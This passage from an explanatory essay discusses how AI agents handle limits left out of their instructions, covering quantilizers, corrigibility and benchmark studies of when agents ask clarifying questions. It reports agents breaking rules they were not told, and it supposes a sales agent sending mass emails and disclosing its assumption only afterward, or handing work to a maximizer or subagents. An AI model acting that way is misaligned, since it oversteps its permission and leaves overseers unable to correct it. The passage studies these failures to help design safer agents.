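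The guarantee also assumes that the effects missing from the objective are all harmful. If ordinary plans also have large hidden benefits, a quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits that made up for them. According to the LessWrong post, only plain imitation of ordinary behaviour has any guarantee when hidden effects can be good or bad without limit. If hidden losses are limited, the agent may as well maximize or imitate.

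Repeated choices weaken the bound. If an agent makes two choices and picks each from the top 12.5%, it can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely, compared with 8 times if it picks from the top 12.5% of whole pairs. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm by assuming that the harms are independent. Emails break this assumption because one unwanted message does little harm, but thousands may get the company's address blocked. The agent should therefore apply the method to its plan for the whole week, not to each message.

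An author replying to comments on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem, but a rough version is easy to build. A language model could draft 100 plans as a sales assistant would, and the scaffold could pick one at random from the best ten. No plan would be more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the model drafted only one. The company would still have to trust that the drafts resemble what careful people do.

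A simpler satisficing agent might decide that the surest way to get 150 leads is to build a maximizer and give it the job. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will probably avoid this if few ordinary plans involve handing work to a maximizer. That condition is less likely to hold for modern agents, which now routinely start subagents.

### Asking for the missing limits

An agent could also ask the company what its request leaves out. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose models whose only overriding goal is to keep a designated person able to guide and correct them. They illustrate the behaviour they want with a hypothetical example in which a user asks such a model to "maximize company profits", and the model first asks about the timeframe, the permitted methods and whether to flag harm to outsiders.

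Asking the company a question before acting can be worth a lot to it. Suppose there is an even chance that the company objects to mass emailing. The emails would bring in 200 leads worth $2,000, but they would do $5,000 of harm if the company objects.

- If the agent sends them without asking, the company loses $500 on average.
- If it sends none, the company gains and loses nothing.
- If it asks first, the company gains $1,000 on average, minus a minute of somebody's time.

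An agent whose only goal is to get leads expects 200 if it sends the emails and 100 if it asks first. It therefore has a reason to ask for another $200 of advertising money, but not for permission to email strangers. If it does ask for permission, that behavior must come from its training or its instructions.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested how often agents ask. They removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks and ran them with five models and four scaffolds, for 20,160 runs in all, including runs with vague or complete information. These are the results for complete tasks and for tasks with something missing:

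| Missing information | Agent asked | Task completed | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Constraints | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

The agents could finish their work without knowing the rules, so little prompted them to ask. The 4.9% is more informative than the low rate of compliance, which doesn't show that the agents were reckless, because the researchers judged them by rules they had not seen and gave them tools that broke those rules. The sales agent could also work without knowing the limit on emails, so it probably wouldn't ask.

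How often agents asked also varied by scaffold. On tasks with missing or vague information, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three scaffolds.

Agents ask for missing details more often when they have an easy way to ask and can't succeed otherwise. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details such as thresholds, file names and time periods from tasks, and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. Agents had consistently failed half of the 100 tool-use tasks without the missing detail. Claude Opus 4.5 asked in 73% of its runs on these tasks, and the share it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 47% to 78%. In code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

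Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of versions with a detail deleted, but on only 19.2% of versions with a vague phrase in its place. Pu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "an appropriate color" lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. "A reasonable number of emails" could have the same effect.

Stating an assumption is a poor substitute for asking. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions for three research agents. The agents mostly didn't notice, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed nothing, perhaps because agents notice the harder gaps. A sales agent might send mass emails and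 report only on Friday that it had assumed this was acceptable.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that in software tasks, performance often levels off or falls as agents ask users more questions, while the burden on users grows. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that prompting alone made models ask questions on every query or ask vague ones, so they trained a model on when and how to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes asking only when the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve the agent's next actions.

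What an agent is told about the user's time also affects how many questions it asks. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average progress rose by 25.6 percentage points. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It got about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions, but a company that tells its agent not to bother anyone will probably hear about fewer missing limits.

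Huang and colleagues advise users to state what the agent may do first, then the result they want, then the inputs it needs, and to add a stopping rule if cost matters. They did not test this advice. For the sales company, it might produce the following request:

- Contact at most 500 people, once each, and nobody who has opted out. Promise no discounts.
- Find 150 leads with working addresses by three o'clock on Friday, and use the last two hours to hand them over.
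- Use search ads and public directories. Spend as little as you can, and never more than $400.
- Stop when you are 95% sure of having 150 good leads. If you can't get there within these limits, send what you have.
- Ask before doing anything that these rules don't cover and that we couldn't undo.

If the checks reduce the uncertainty as in the earlier example, a maximizer could meet this request with about $240 of ads, or less if the directories supply some of the leads.
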